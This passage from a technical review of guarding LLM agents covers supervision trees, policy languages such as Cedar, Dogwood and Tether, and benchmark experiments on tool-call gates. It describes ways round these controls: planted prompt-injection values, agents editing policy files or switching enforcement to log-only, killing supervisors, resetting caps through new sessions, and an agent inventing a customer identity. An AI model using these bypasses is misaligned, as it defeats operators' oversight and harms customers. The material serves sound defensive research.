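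Limiting the context to the most recent turns helped the models that did not reason first. This works well for a running total, because only the latest value matters, but would work less well for an airline agent that had to remember a promise from the start of the conversation. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, and estimated that 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They warn that whether a step in these tasks was correct is often a matter of judgement.

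Models perform worse in long conversations even when nobody plants errors in them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance fell by 39% on average when the instructions arrived over several turns instead of all at once. According to *SeDT* (2026), which summarises the study, models' best-case performance fell by 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew by 112%. The models tended to settle on an answer too early and then failed to recover. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the mathematics task with the models' earlier answers removed, which restored part of the lost performance. These results favour a restart that gives the new context all the known facts at once, though neither study tested restarts of an agent.

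*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the transcript recorded a failed tool call, the probability of choosing that call again from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the presence of the call's text, regardless of the error message's content.

Gumaan then ran a half-billion-parameter model on 24 tasks at temperature zero. With the usual transcript, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated earlier failures. When the harness deleted each failed attempt before the next try, this rose to 80%, because the model had the same context as before and wrote the same call. Blocking the exact text of failed calls reduced repeats to 8%, but the agent solved no more tasks than before.

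Woo and colleagues observed the opposite problem in larger open models. When a fault was temporary and repeating the call was the right response, five of six models repeated it in at most 37% of cases. Their remedy kept the failed exchange and added a user turn that described the failure and recommended a next step. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, this raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Llama models made severe errors about when to stop if the harness removed the failed exchange, and keeping it avoided these errors. The remedy had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 tasks that includes silent data corruption.

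A restart is therefore most likely to help when the new context contains something useful that the old one lacked, such as a short description of the fault, the facts established so far, or the real state of the booking. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026) proposes a supervision tree that reloads the last accepted checkpoint, adds evidence of the error and narrows the task. After a set number of restarts, it escalates, eventually to a person. This is a design proposal, and the experiments with fresh contexts used mostly small or older models. Sinha's results also suggest that models that reason first may be less affected by old errors.

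### Faults in the supervisor

A supervisor can itself fail or become a bottleneck. *Supervision Without Blocking* (2026) notes that an OTP supervisor does one thing at a time and blocks during each restart or termination step. If an agent called a language model while starting up and the reply took a minute, the supervisor could not restart any other child in that minute. Startup code should therefore be short and leave model calls until later.

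A supervisor also needs protection from the agent. If both run under the same operating-system account, an agent with shell access may be able to kill the supervisor or change its restart limit. The supervisor's parent would restart it if it died, but would not detect a changed limit. Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof applies here too, and running the agent under a separate account or in a sandbox can help meet it.

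The main evidence for OTP's approach is its record in telephone systems. Armstrong's largest example is Ericsson's AXD301 switch, which had more than 1.7 million lines of Erlang code by 2003 and a reputation as one of the company's most reliable products. He does not compare it with a similar switch built without supervision trees.

No controlled comparison of language-model agents with and without a supervision tree appears to exist. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues surveyed the simpler error handlers in agent frameworks, such as LangChain's tools for retrying failed calls, and found no controlled evaluation of those either. An informative experiment would inject the same faults into the same agent under simple retries, fresh restarts and a full supervision tree, then count completed tasks and duplicated external effects.

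## Engineering practice: policies written as code

A supervision tree can restart the airline's refund agent, but it doesn't determine which refunds are lawful. With policy-as-code, engineers write such rules in a separate language that a small program evaluates, so people can review, version and test them apart from the agent. An if-statement inside `pay_refund` would work well for one tool, but an airline with forty tools would end up with rules in forty places, and an auditor would have to read program code to find them.

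### Deciding and enforcing

An enforcement point and a decision point apply the policy together. The enforcement point intercepts the model's proposed call and holds it while collecting the facts a rule may need, such as the caller's identity, the tool, the arguments and the time. It sends these facts to the decision point, which evaluates the policy against them and returns allow or deny. The enforcement point then runs the call or returns a refusal to the model.

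With this split, one set of rules can serve many agents, and engineers can test a decision without running an agent. But the decision point cannot block calls that never reach the enforcement point, and it may decide wrongly if the enforcement point sends it a wrong fact. Code in the enforcement point, outside the policy, also determines whether the gate fails open or closed when the decision point does not answer.

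### A refund policy in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Suppose several airlines share one refund service, and each airline is a tenant whose bookings the others must not touch. A short Cedar policy for the service could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_refund", resource)
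unless { principal.tenant == resource.tenant };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request (here an airline's agent), the resource is what the request acts on (here a booking), and the context holds other facts, including the tool's arguments. The table shows how Cedar decides three calls by Northern Air's agent.

| Booking belongs to | Amount | Permit applies | Forbid applies | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
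| Northern Air | $420 | Yes | No | Allow |
| Northern Air | $620 | No | No | Deny |
| Southern Air | $420 | Yes | Yes | Deny |

Cedar denies the $620 refund because no permit covers it. This is default deny, the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Cedar also denies the refund on Southern Air's booking, because a forbid that applies always overrides a permit, regardless of the order of the policies. A security team can therefore write the tenant rule once, and no permit that another team adds later will weaken it.

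This design is vulnerable to errors because Cedar skips any policy whose condition raises one. If a booking record has no tenant field, the tenant comparison raises an error, Cedar skips the forbid, and the permit lets the refund through. If the tenant condition were in the permit instead, Cedar would skip the permit and deny the refund by default. Cedar can also check policies against a schema, which describes the fields in each record, and reject a policy that reads a field that may be absent. This check relies on the schema matching the actual records.

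Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine that predates language-model agents, uses the policy language Rego. Rego rules can take and return arbitrary structured data, so a policy could return a list of reasons or a reduced refund amount instead of a yes or no. Rego has no built-in way of combining permissions and prohibitions, so the policy author must write the logic that gives prohibitions priority. The author also writes `default allow := false` to deny requests by default. Without that line, a request that no rule covers produces no value, and the enforcement point must handle the missing result. Cedar is deliberately less flexible. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the language excludes loops and stateful operations so that evaluation always ends and a program can analyse a policy for every possible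 request.

### AgentCore Policy: a deployed gateway

AWS's Cedar-based policy service became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The service enforces policies at a gateway between agents and their remote tools. The gateway reaches these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. It can also route requests to language models, other agents and knowledge bases, according to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026). Once an operator attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every tool call that no policy permits. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out those that the policies would always deny.

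The policies in AWS's examples use facts from three sources: the caller's signed identity token, the gateway's clock and the arguments of the call. The model cannot alter the token, but it writes the arguments. One example forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, and takes the order date from the arguments. If the model writes a date within the last 90 days, the policy allows the refund even when the order is older. The refund service therefore still has to compare the date with the order record.

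Operators can write Cedar themselves or describe a rule in English. AWS describes several checks on the resulting policies:

1. A language model translates the description into Cedar.
2. A program generates a schema from the tools' descriptions, and Cedar rejects drafts that name tools or arguments that do not exist.
3. Cedar Analysis converts each draft into a mathematical formula and looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. A refund permit that requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum can never apply, because its author wrote "and" for "or".
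4. When an operator attaches the policies to a gateway, the analysis covers the whole set. It would catch, for example, a permit for Gold customers' refunds below $100 that a forbid on their refunds below $500 cancels entirely.

The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, a discount applies to orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition goods. An editor adds a condition that limits the exception to limited-edition orders above 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, so the analysis labels the new version "more permissive", even though the added condition makes it look stricter.

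These controls apply only to tool traffic that goes through the gateway. If an agent has a shell in its own environment and a credential for the payment service, it can call the service directly. Operators can prevent this by having the payment service accept only the gateway's credential, as the Sovereign Execution Broker design does for cloud infrastructure. The gateway also has no control over what a permitted tool does internally, so permitting a tool that runs arbitrary database queries gives the agent access to nearly everything in the database. AWS also documents a `LOG_ONLY` mode, meant for testing, in which the engine records its decisions but the gateway does not enforce them.

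### Rules about earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so it cannot require an approval before a refund or cap a running total. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which adds conditions on past events to Cedar. One example policy in AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* permits a bank transfer only if an identity check on the same account succeeded in the previous 15 minutes.

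Dogwood distinguishes a request from its response, and a rule's author can easily choose the wrong one. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives AWS's example of a $5,000 cap on transfers. An agent proposes three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. The third transfer is refused only if the rule adds up requests.

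Counting requests also has a drawback, because the total includes attempts the gate refused. In Ray's example of a cap of 500, the refused transfer of 100 left room for a later one of 50. A Dogwood cap on requests would refuse the 50 too, because all four attempts add up to 600. An agent that keeps retrying a refused transfer therefore uses up its allowance. A gate could avoid both problems by reserving the amount when it admits a transfer and releasing it if the transfer fails, but it would need to keep more state than a list of events.

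The extra power also reduces assurance. InfoQ reports that Cedar's formal analysis does not cover conditions on past events, which is AWS's stated reason for making Dogwood a separate language. The history must also be trustworthy, which requires authenticated events, reliable timestamps, durable storage and separation between tenants. In AgentCore, the history covers only a single session. AWS says the service cannot enforce a daily cap across all of a customer's concurrent sessions, so an agent that opens a second session starts with a new allowance.

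The same guide shows how much a drafted policy depends on the wording of its source document. A bank's document says to block a transfer if the total "transferred" in 12 hours would exceed $50,000, but it doesn't specify whether failed attempts count. The drafting service counted them. The service sets aside rules that no gate can apply, such as acting in the customer's best financial interest. AWS says validation checks that the remaining drafts are well formed and use names that exist, but not that they match what the author meant.

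### Triggers and contracts

Researchers have built languages that let a rule do more than allow or deny. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, give each rule a trigger, a set of conditions and an enforcement action:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

In one AgentSpec rule, the harness checks before a transfer whether the recipient is a family member, and asks the user if not. Other rules can stop the run, perform a fixed action or have the model re-examine its plan. Re-examination is weaker than a refusal because it returns the decision to the model that proposed the action. The rules' conditions are Python functions that can read the user's request and the run so far. AgentSpec allows any call that triggers no rule, whereas Cedar denies calls by default.

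On simulated household tasks, an agent without rules carried out as many as 79% of the hazardous instructions in one category. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For code, Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions. By their counts, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run (79%). Excluding two categories in which the agent's programs lacked the requested flaw raises the share to 91%. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless.

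They wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the same test sets. The results therefore show that the language can express suitable rules, but not that an engineer would have thought of them in advance. In a harder test, OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote rules from a tenth of the examples. Its rules caught 87% of the remaining risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

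ContrAgent handles rules about whole sequences of calls. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write each rule as an assume-guarantee contract, a form engineers already use for control systems. The assumption is what the agent's surroundings must supply, such as valid authorisation data from a policy service. The guarantee is what the agent must then do, such as issue refunds only after approval and only up to a limit. If something goes wrong, an operator can tell whether the agent or the policy service failed to meet its part of the contract.

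Each contract corresponds to an automaton, and ContrAgent checks proposed calls against it much as Ray's gate does. To save computation, ContrAgent simplifies the contract's rule step by step instead of building the full automaton. This method never reports a false violation, but it can detect a real one late. By then, the gate may already have admitted the call that made the violation unavoidable. If a contract requires a confirmation at some point after a refund, ContrAgent can remind the agent at the end of the session but cannot make it comply.

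Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven domains. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

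With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The researchers compiled ContrAgent's contracts from the exact tree of constraints that the benchmark supplies for each procedure, an advantage few companies could reproduce. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, they had to work from written policies. Their 37 rules for that benchmark depend only on tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They omitted rules that need facts from the database, such as the airline's 24-hour rule. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers also work.

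### Where the data came from

A call can satisfy every rule about its tool and amount and still send money to a card number that an attacker planted in a booking note. To catch this, the gate has to track where each argument came from. Xiao and colleagues tested a simple version on recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models. They treated a value as untrusted if it appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's message. ContrAgent blocked a call with external effects if its target was untrusted and was not one of the task's legitimate targets. This reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. The replay counted an attack as stopped at the first block and could not show what the agent would have tried next. The legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed gate would not have.

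Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some, for example, only diverted the agent from its task. The other 18% led the agent to make a harmful call using only legitimate values as arguments, so the gate had no untrusted target to block.

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tracks data more thoroughly. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, with no access to tools, extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted recipients, and a policy checks the labels before each call. A booking note containing "cancel all other reservations" cannot add a step, because the model that wrote the program never read the note. The note can still contain a false card number, but the label records the number's origin,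 so a policy can forbid refunds to cards from that source. If the policy accepts notes as a source, the call runs with the false number.

Progent limits an agent's privileges rather than tracking the provenance of its data. Its rules list the tools and argument values that a task needs, so an agent asked to change a seat has no permission to pay refunds, whatever it reads. *Tether* groups Progent with Cedar as a system that judges each call without considering the history of the data. A language model can draft Progent's rules from the user's request and revise them during a run. This saves an engineer from writing rules for every task, but if the model revises them after reading untrusted text, an attacker may be able to influence them.

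### Why a shell is hard to govern

These designs work best when each tool has known effects. `pay_refund` takes a booking and an amount, so a rule can refer to both. A shell tool takes a single string, which may not show what the command will do. For example, `python tidy.py` could delete files, send data abroad and start a background process. Different strings can also have the same effect. `cp a b` and `cat a > b` both copy a file, so a rule that matches only `cp` misses the second.

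*Tether* compares how several languages handle one rule: an agent may upload a status report to an outside site but must never send a confidential inventory outside. Suppose the agent uploads the report, overwrites the report file with the inventory, and uploads that file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the gate should allow the first and refuse the second.

| Language | What its rule can refer to | Outcome |
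|---|---|---|
| OpenShell, NVIDIA's agent sandbox | Permitted paths, programs and hosts | Allows both uploads |
| Cedar | The current request | Allows both uploads |
| Dogwood with separate file tools | A copy event in the past 24 hours | Refuses the second upload, unless the copy is older or went through another file |
| Dogwood with a shell tool | The exact text of an earlier command | Refuses the second upload only after that exact `cp` command |
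| Tether | A label on the report file | Refuses the second upload after any number of copies |

A Dogwood author can add a rule for copies made through one intermediate file, and another for copies made through two. But each sequence of copying methods needs its own pattern, so covering three methods and chains of up to three copies requires 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 patterns. A broader rule could block uploads of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block reports made from public templates. Tether's developers wrote all the versions, and a Dogwood expert might find a better one, but Dogwood, unlike Tether, does not store a label for each file.

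Tether ranks files as public, internal, sensitive or secret. A copy takes the rank of its source. If a command prints a file's contents, the agent's whole context takes on that rank, and so does anything the agent writes from that context. While Tether traces a command's system calls in the provisional file system, a proxy holds each network request until the policy has approved every action so far. Tether can discard the file changes later, but it can't take back a request it has already forwarded, even if the same script then does something forbidden.

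System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether data passed between them. Tether treats every such case as a transfer. Searching the whole disk with `grep -r` therefore counts as reading every secret file, and Tether then blocks much of what the agent does. In replays of recorded coding runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope. It also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%), 17 of those 74 because of such reads. Claude Code's reviewer model, given the same rules as text, caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs. Tether's scope excludes background processes and database queries, which it can block but not analyse, and attacks such as a malicious edit to a file the agent is supposed to change.

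An operator can also replace the shell with a narrower interface. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, in which agents write scripts in a small language that cannot access the system directly. Every file read or service restart goes through an operation that Rex provides and checks against a Cedar policy. The gate then receives typed requests, but the agent loses the ordinary Linux programs that make a shell useful.

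### Who may change the policy

Anyone who can edit a policy can grant themselves any permission it denies. *Tether* assumes an attacker who knows every rule but cannot change any of them, so its proofs don't cover an attacker who can. If the policy file is in a repository that a coding agent can write to, the agent can widen its own permissions with an ordinary commit. It may do so without any attack, simply because a deployment failed with an error that points to the policy.

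Rules kept outside the agent's code still need protection from the agent. In AgentCore, a command puts a policy into force, and in AWS's example the same command sets how strictly the service validates the policy. An agent with broad cloud credentials might be able to run that command or switch the policy engine to `LOG_ONLY`, so its account should not have permission to do either. Letting a model draft rules is less dangerous, as long as a person has to adopt them. According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, a draft needs a separate step to become a policy, and the service deletes drafts after seven days.

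Teams can also divide authority over policies. In Cedar, a permit never overrides a forbid, so a security team can own the forbids and let application teams write permits. Tether similarly has a required policy that no other rule can loosen. Using the comparison tool in Cedar Analysis, teams could require one approval for changes that narrow permissions and two for changes that widen them.

The data a policy reads needs the same protection as its rules, because adding a host to an approved list or relabelling a file from secret to public changes the verdict without touching the policy. Missing data also causes errors. If the event log loses a transfer, a cap undercounts and lets too much money through, while if it loses an approval, the gate refuses a refund that someone had approved. Where possible, engineers should write rules so that a missing record leads to a refusal, at least for payments.

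The same choice arises for calls that no rule mentions. Tether's benchmark policy allows them, as AgentSpec does, because a coding agent performs far too many harmless operations to list. The policy is therefore safe only if someone has thought of every kind of harmful operation. When Tether's tracing timed out in the experiments, the researchers counted the run as allowed. This affected only one attack, which Tether had already blocked, but it would matter much more if an attacker could cause timeouts.

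### A correct engine and the right policy

The $420 refund that the Cedar policy allowed could be the one that the traveller requested three days after booking, which the airline's cancellation policy forbids. Cedar applied its two rules correctly, but they check only the amount and the tenant, not when the traveller booked. Proofs about policy engines cannot detect this kind of error, because they show only that the engine applies the policy it is given.

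The table separates what each project proves or argues from its design from what it only tests.

| System | State it keeps | Proved or argued | Only tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | None between calls | Its analysis of policies, with a machine-checked proof | That the production code matches the verified model |
| AgentSpec | The run so far | Nothing | Whether rules catch unsafe actions |
| ContrAgent | Past events, stored values, counters | On paper, that live checks and later replays agree on safety properties | Whether contracts prevent violations and attacks |
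| CaMeL | The source and permitted readers of each value | From the design, that untrusted text cannot add steps | How many tasks it can still complete |
| Progent | The current rules | From the design, that a call outside the rules cannot run | Whether the rules suit the task |
| Tether | A label for each file and host, the agent's own label, its privilege level | How rules combine, and seven properties of one policy, with machine-checked proofs | Whether it infers actions correctly, and whether the policy suits the work |

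*Tether* goes furthest towards proving something about a policy itself. It uses Lean, a language whose small core program checks proofs, to prove that its 24-rule benchmark policy permits no sequence of actions, however long, that breaks any of seven properties. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context. A language model helped write the proofs, which does no harm because Lean rejects invalid ones. These properties are much closer to what an operator wants than a statement about how rules combine, but someone still had to choose them, and they concern abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload".

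No proof covers the step from real system calls to those abstract actions. The developers tested it by generating random chains of file operations, running them in many different ways and comparing the results with the correct answers. They also had a model try to break the system on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of the system as the developers fixed the gaps it exposed, such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file two names.

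The benchmark runs provide weaker evidence that the policy suits the work. The developers used a language model to refine the rules until they no longer blocked too many harmless benchmark runs, so the policy would probably block more than 4.7% of harmless runs in service. Even 4.7% would be a burden. If one run in a thousand contained an attack, a gate that caught every attack would block about 48 of the thousand runs, and 47 of those would be harmless. The researchers also say that SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to get practical policies.

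An airline can get better evidence by turning each clause of its written policy into a few example requests with known answers and running them against the decision point after every change. An obvious case, a refund requested three days after booking, would have exposed the missing condition. Running the gate in `LOG_ONLY` mode on real traffic shows which legitimate requests the policy would refuse. It reveals calls the policy would wrongly allow only if someone also reviews the calls it would allow. The agent never receives a refusal in this mode, so the log doesn't show how the agent would respond to one.

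## Controlled experiments: what gates do to violations and task success

Controlled experiments can show how agents respond to refusals, because researchers run the same tasks with and without an active gate. The results differ widely. In one experiment, four short rules raised task success by 12 percentage points. In another, a reviewer model at least doubled the tokens each run used, with no clear change in success.

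### A simulated customer and a real database

Most of these experiments use τ-bench, the source of the airline's cancellation policy, or its successor, τ²-bench. In each task, a language model plays a customer who has a goal and sometimes a false story. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the state a correct run would have produced. τ²-bench has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools for operating their own device.

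The airline's tools do not check the policy, so a forbidden cancellation goes through and returns a normal result. This is a silent violation, a forbidden write that raises no error. An operator has no reason to retry the run because nothing signals that it went wrong. The retail tools check many of the rules themselves, such as whether an order is still pending, and a call that breaks one of those rules returns an error and changes nothing.

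Because the score depends on the final database, an agent can succeed by changing nothing when the policy forbids what the customer wants. A gate can therefore turn a failure into a success by refusing a call. The score also doesn't detect violations that leave the final database correct, such as cancelling an eligible booking before the customer confirms.

### Four coded gates

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested coded gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Each gate is a short deterministic function that reads the proposed call and the current database, then either allows the call or refuses it with a reason. The gates are fail-open and use neither a model nor the benchmark's answers. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and attempted each of the 50 tasks five times.

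Without gates, the agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%). In 78% of its failures, the database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. That share can include runs in which the agent left out a required change, so it may overstate how common silent violations were. With the gates, the agent succeeded in 105 runs (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). The number of tasks it completed in all five runs rose from 4 to 13. A repeat with new random seeds and 15 runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

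Reddy and colleagues also tried the gates on gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They did not repeat this test, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, so the true gain could be close to zero.

A gate can only change a run in which it refuses something, so the table groups the tasks by whether any gate refused something. The last column shows each group's change multiplied by its share of the 50 tasks.

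| Model | Tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates | Part of the overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 26 where a gate fired | 13.8% | 33.1% | 10.0 points |
| gpt-4o-mini | 24 where none fired | 46.7% | 51.7% | 2.4 points |
| gpt-5.2 | 18 where a gate fired | 33.3% | 66.7% | 12.0 points |
| gpt-5.2 | 32 where none fired | 76.9% | 74.4% | −1.6 points |

Most of the gain came from tasks where a gate fired, as expected if the gates caused it. The changes in the other tasks are probably chance and indicate roughly how noisy the experiment is.

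### Which gates earned their place

Reddy and colleagues audited the individual refusals, using the four gates and a fifth gate they tried but left out of the main test. They counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also did not include the call.

| Gate | What it refuses | Refusals | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that break the fare, timing, insurance or flown-segment rules | 161 | 100% |
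| Read before write | Changes to a record the agent has not read | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage | Updates that misprice free bags or remove bags | 42 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy (left out) | Not described | 18 | 83% |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. It was deterministic and used the same database as the other gates, so its errors came from how the researchers had written the rule. An operator who looked only at the overall gain would not have noticed these errors.

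Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate, but their evidence for this is weaker than the audit. They removed the five gates one at a time. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points, and removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. If the cancellation gate produced a gain of about 12 points, removing it should lower success by more than 2 points, unless another gate was blocking many of the same calls. All these changes are also about as large as the chance variation in the tasks where no gate fired.

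The cancellation gate was most useful in a task where the customer gives a false booking time to get a forbidden cancellation. Across several models and settings, agents with the gate solved this task 16 times out of 16, and agents without it at most once in 16. The gate takes the booking time from the database, so the customer's false claim doesn't affect its decision. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs. Gu and Zhu's calculation about agents that keep proposing a forbidden action describes this kind of loop.

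### Where gates add nothing

Two control experiments support the explanation that these gates work by stopping silent violations. In the first, Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight retail tasks where the tools already enforce many of the rules. Success fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37. The difference could be chance, but a bug in the gates also blocked some corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. The second used BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark where bad calls usually return errors. A gate that checked whether tools and arguments existed never fired in 200 tasks, and success stayed about the same (52.5% and 51.0%).

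The gain in success also depends on the choice of tasks. On eight airline tasks chosen because they produce many silent violations, the same gates raised success by 30 points instead of 12.4. A company can therefore expect a gain in proportion to how often its agent proposes forbidden writes that its tools would accept.

The only positive result comes from airline tasks. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools and tasks likely to lead agents into violations, but found none. They also wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks each time, so the repeat with new seeds does not show that the gates would work on new tasks. They did not test whether stating the gated rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much. Stronger wording could not have exposed a false booking time, but it might have prevented some of the honest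 mistakes.

### A reviewer model in place of code

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, replaced the coded gate with a language model. They used the original τ-bench, with 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, and two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which have about 20 billion and 9 billion parameters. They compared three designs over 2,970 runs:

- **Direct tool calling:** the model proposes a call and the harness executes it.
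- **Planner, actor and verifier:** the same model takes all three roles under different prompts, and the verifier can reject a proposal for general reasons, such as an unverified identity.
- **The same with policy rules:** the verifier's prompt also contains the domain's safety rules.

After a rejection, the actor receives the verifier's criticism and tries again. If the verifier rejects three attempts in a row, the harness accepts the third anyway. Sah and colleagues counted a success as safe only if the run contained no violation. The table shows the share of tasks completed, and the share completed safely in brackets.

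| Model and domain | Direct | Verifier | Verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Runs with the verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as runs without it, and the verifier did not clearly change how many tasks the agents completed. Safe success stayed below 5% in all but one setting. It was just as rare without a verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rate, but it did not fix it either.

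This is surprising because Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of violating proposals. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of a violation. The audit counted any use of an invented identifier, and found at least one in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up an account for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. But the verifier's published prompt requires it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, including a kind of call that the audit often counted as a violation.

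Agents rarely recovered after a block, but they also completed few tasks when nothing was blocked. Sah and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B agents went on to complete the task after about 21% of blocks in airline runs and almost none in retail, where the figure for safety rejections rests on three cases. Across all runs with a verifier, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when there were no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% when there were rejections but no tool errors, and 7.7% when there were both. A rejection alone was associated with only a small drop in success.

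### Why the two experiments disagree

Both teams measured plain task completion. Coded gates raised it by 12 points, and the reviewer model did not raise it. The most likely reason is that a coded gate compares the booking time in the database with the clock on every cancellation, whereas Sah's verifier had to identify the relevant rule and apply it to the conversation, using the same small model that had just made the mistake. Even different models share many errors, as Kohli's panel of judges showed.

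The verifier could still catch violations when the conversation contained the relevant facts. In one airline task, a customer claimed to have booked 10 hours earlier. The agent had already looked up the reservation, which was older than that, but started to process the refund anyway. The verifier rejected the refund, and the agent explained the policy and transferred the customer.

Sah's design accepts the last proposal after three rejections, so an agent that keeps proposing a violation will always get it through. This hardly affected the averages in these experiments, because only 28 runs reached three rejections in a row. When Sah and colleagues reanalysed the logs, counting those runs as failures, success changed by at most 0.3 points.

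Neither experiment provides much evidence about current models, because gpt-4o-mini is two years old and models with 9 or 20 billion parameters are small by today's standards. The gates fired in 83 of 250 runs with gpt-4o-mini but in 43 of 250 with gpt-5.2, which fits Rabanser and colleagues' finding that newer models break the airline's rules less often and so leave gates fewer violations to prevent. A stronger model may also make better use of a refusal, and in gpt-5.2's runs, success doubled on the tasks where a gate fired. But gates also lowered success on three of gpt-5.2's tasks. Similarly, some attacks in Ray's paired reruns succeeded only with a gate in place.

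### Giving the agent a reason

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate with a machine-checked proof that its checking procedure admits a call only if the formal meaning of the policy allows it. The policies are written in Lean, the proof language that the Tether project also uses. Permit and forbid rules work much as they do in Cedar. A third kind of rule, the requirement, adds a condition that must hold whenever the rule applies. Rules can also refer to past events, such as an earlier look at the same order. If a relevant rule hits an error, LeanGuard refuses the call, whereas Cedar would skip that rule. A customer's confirmation covers one exact call and works once.

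Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, once on each of τ²-bench's 278 tasks. They compared three conditions: no gate, a gate that returned a bare refusal, and a gate whose refusal included the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

| | No gate | Bare refusal | Refusal with reason and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
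| Forbidden calls that changed the database | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Distinct actions refused | n/a | 620 | 526 |
| Of these, later executed lawfully | n/a | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

The bare refusal reduced task completion, while the smaller drop with hints could be chance. Hints also cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated themselves less. The 9.1% recovery rate is less poor than it sounds, because it includes only actions that the agent later carried out lawfully. It does not count cases where the agent correctly dropped the action, such as when a customer asked for a refund that the policy forbids.

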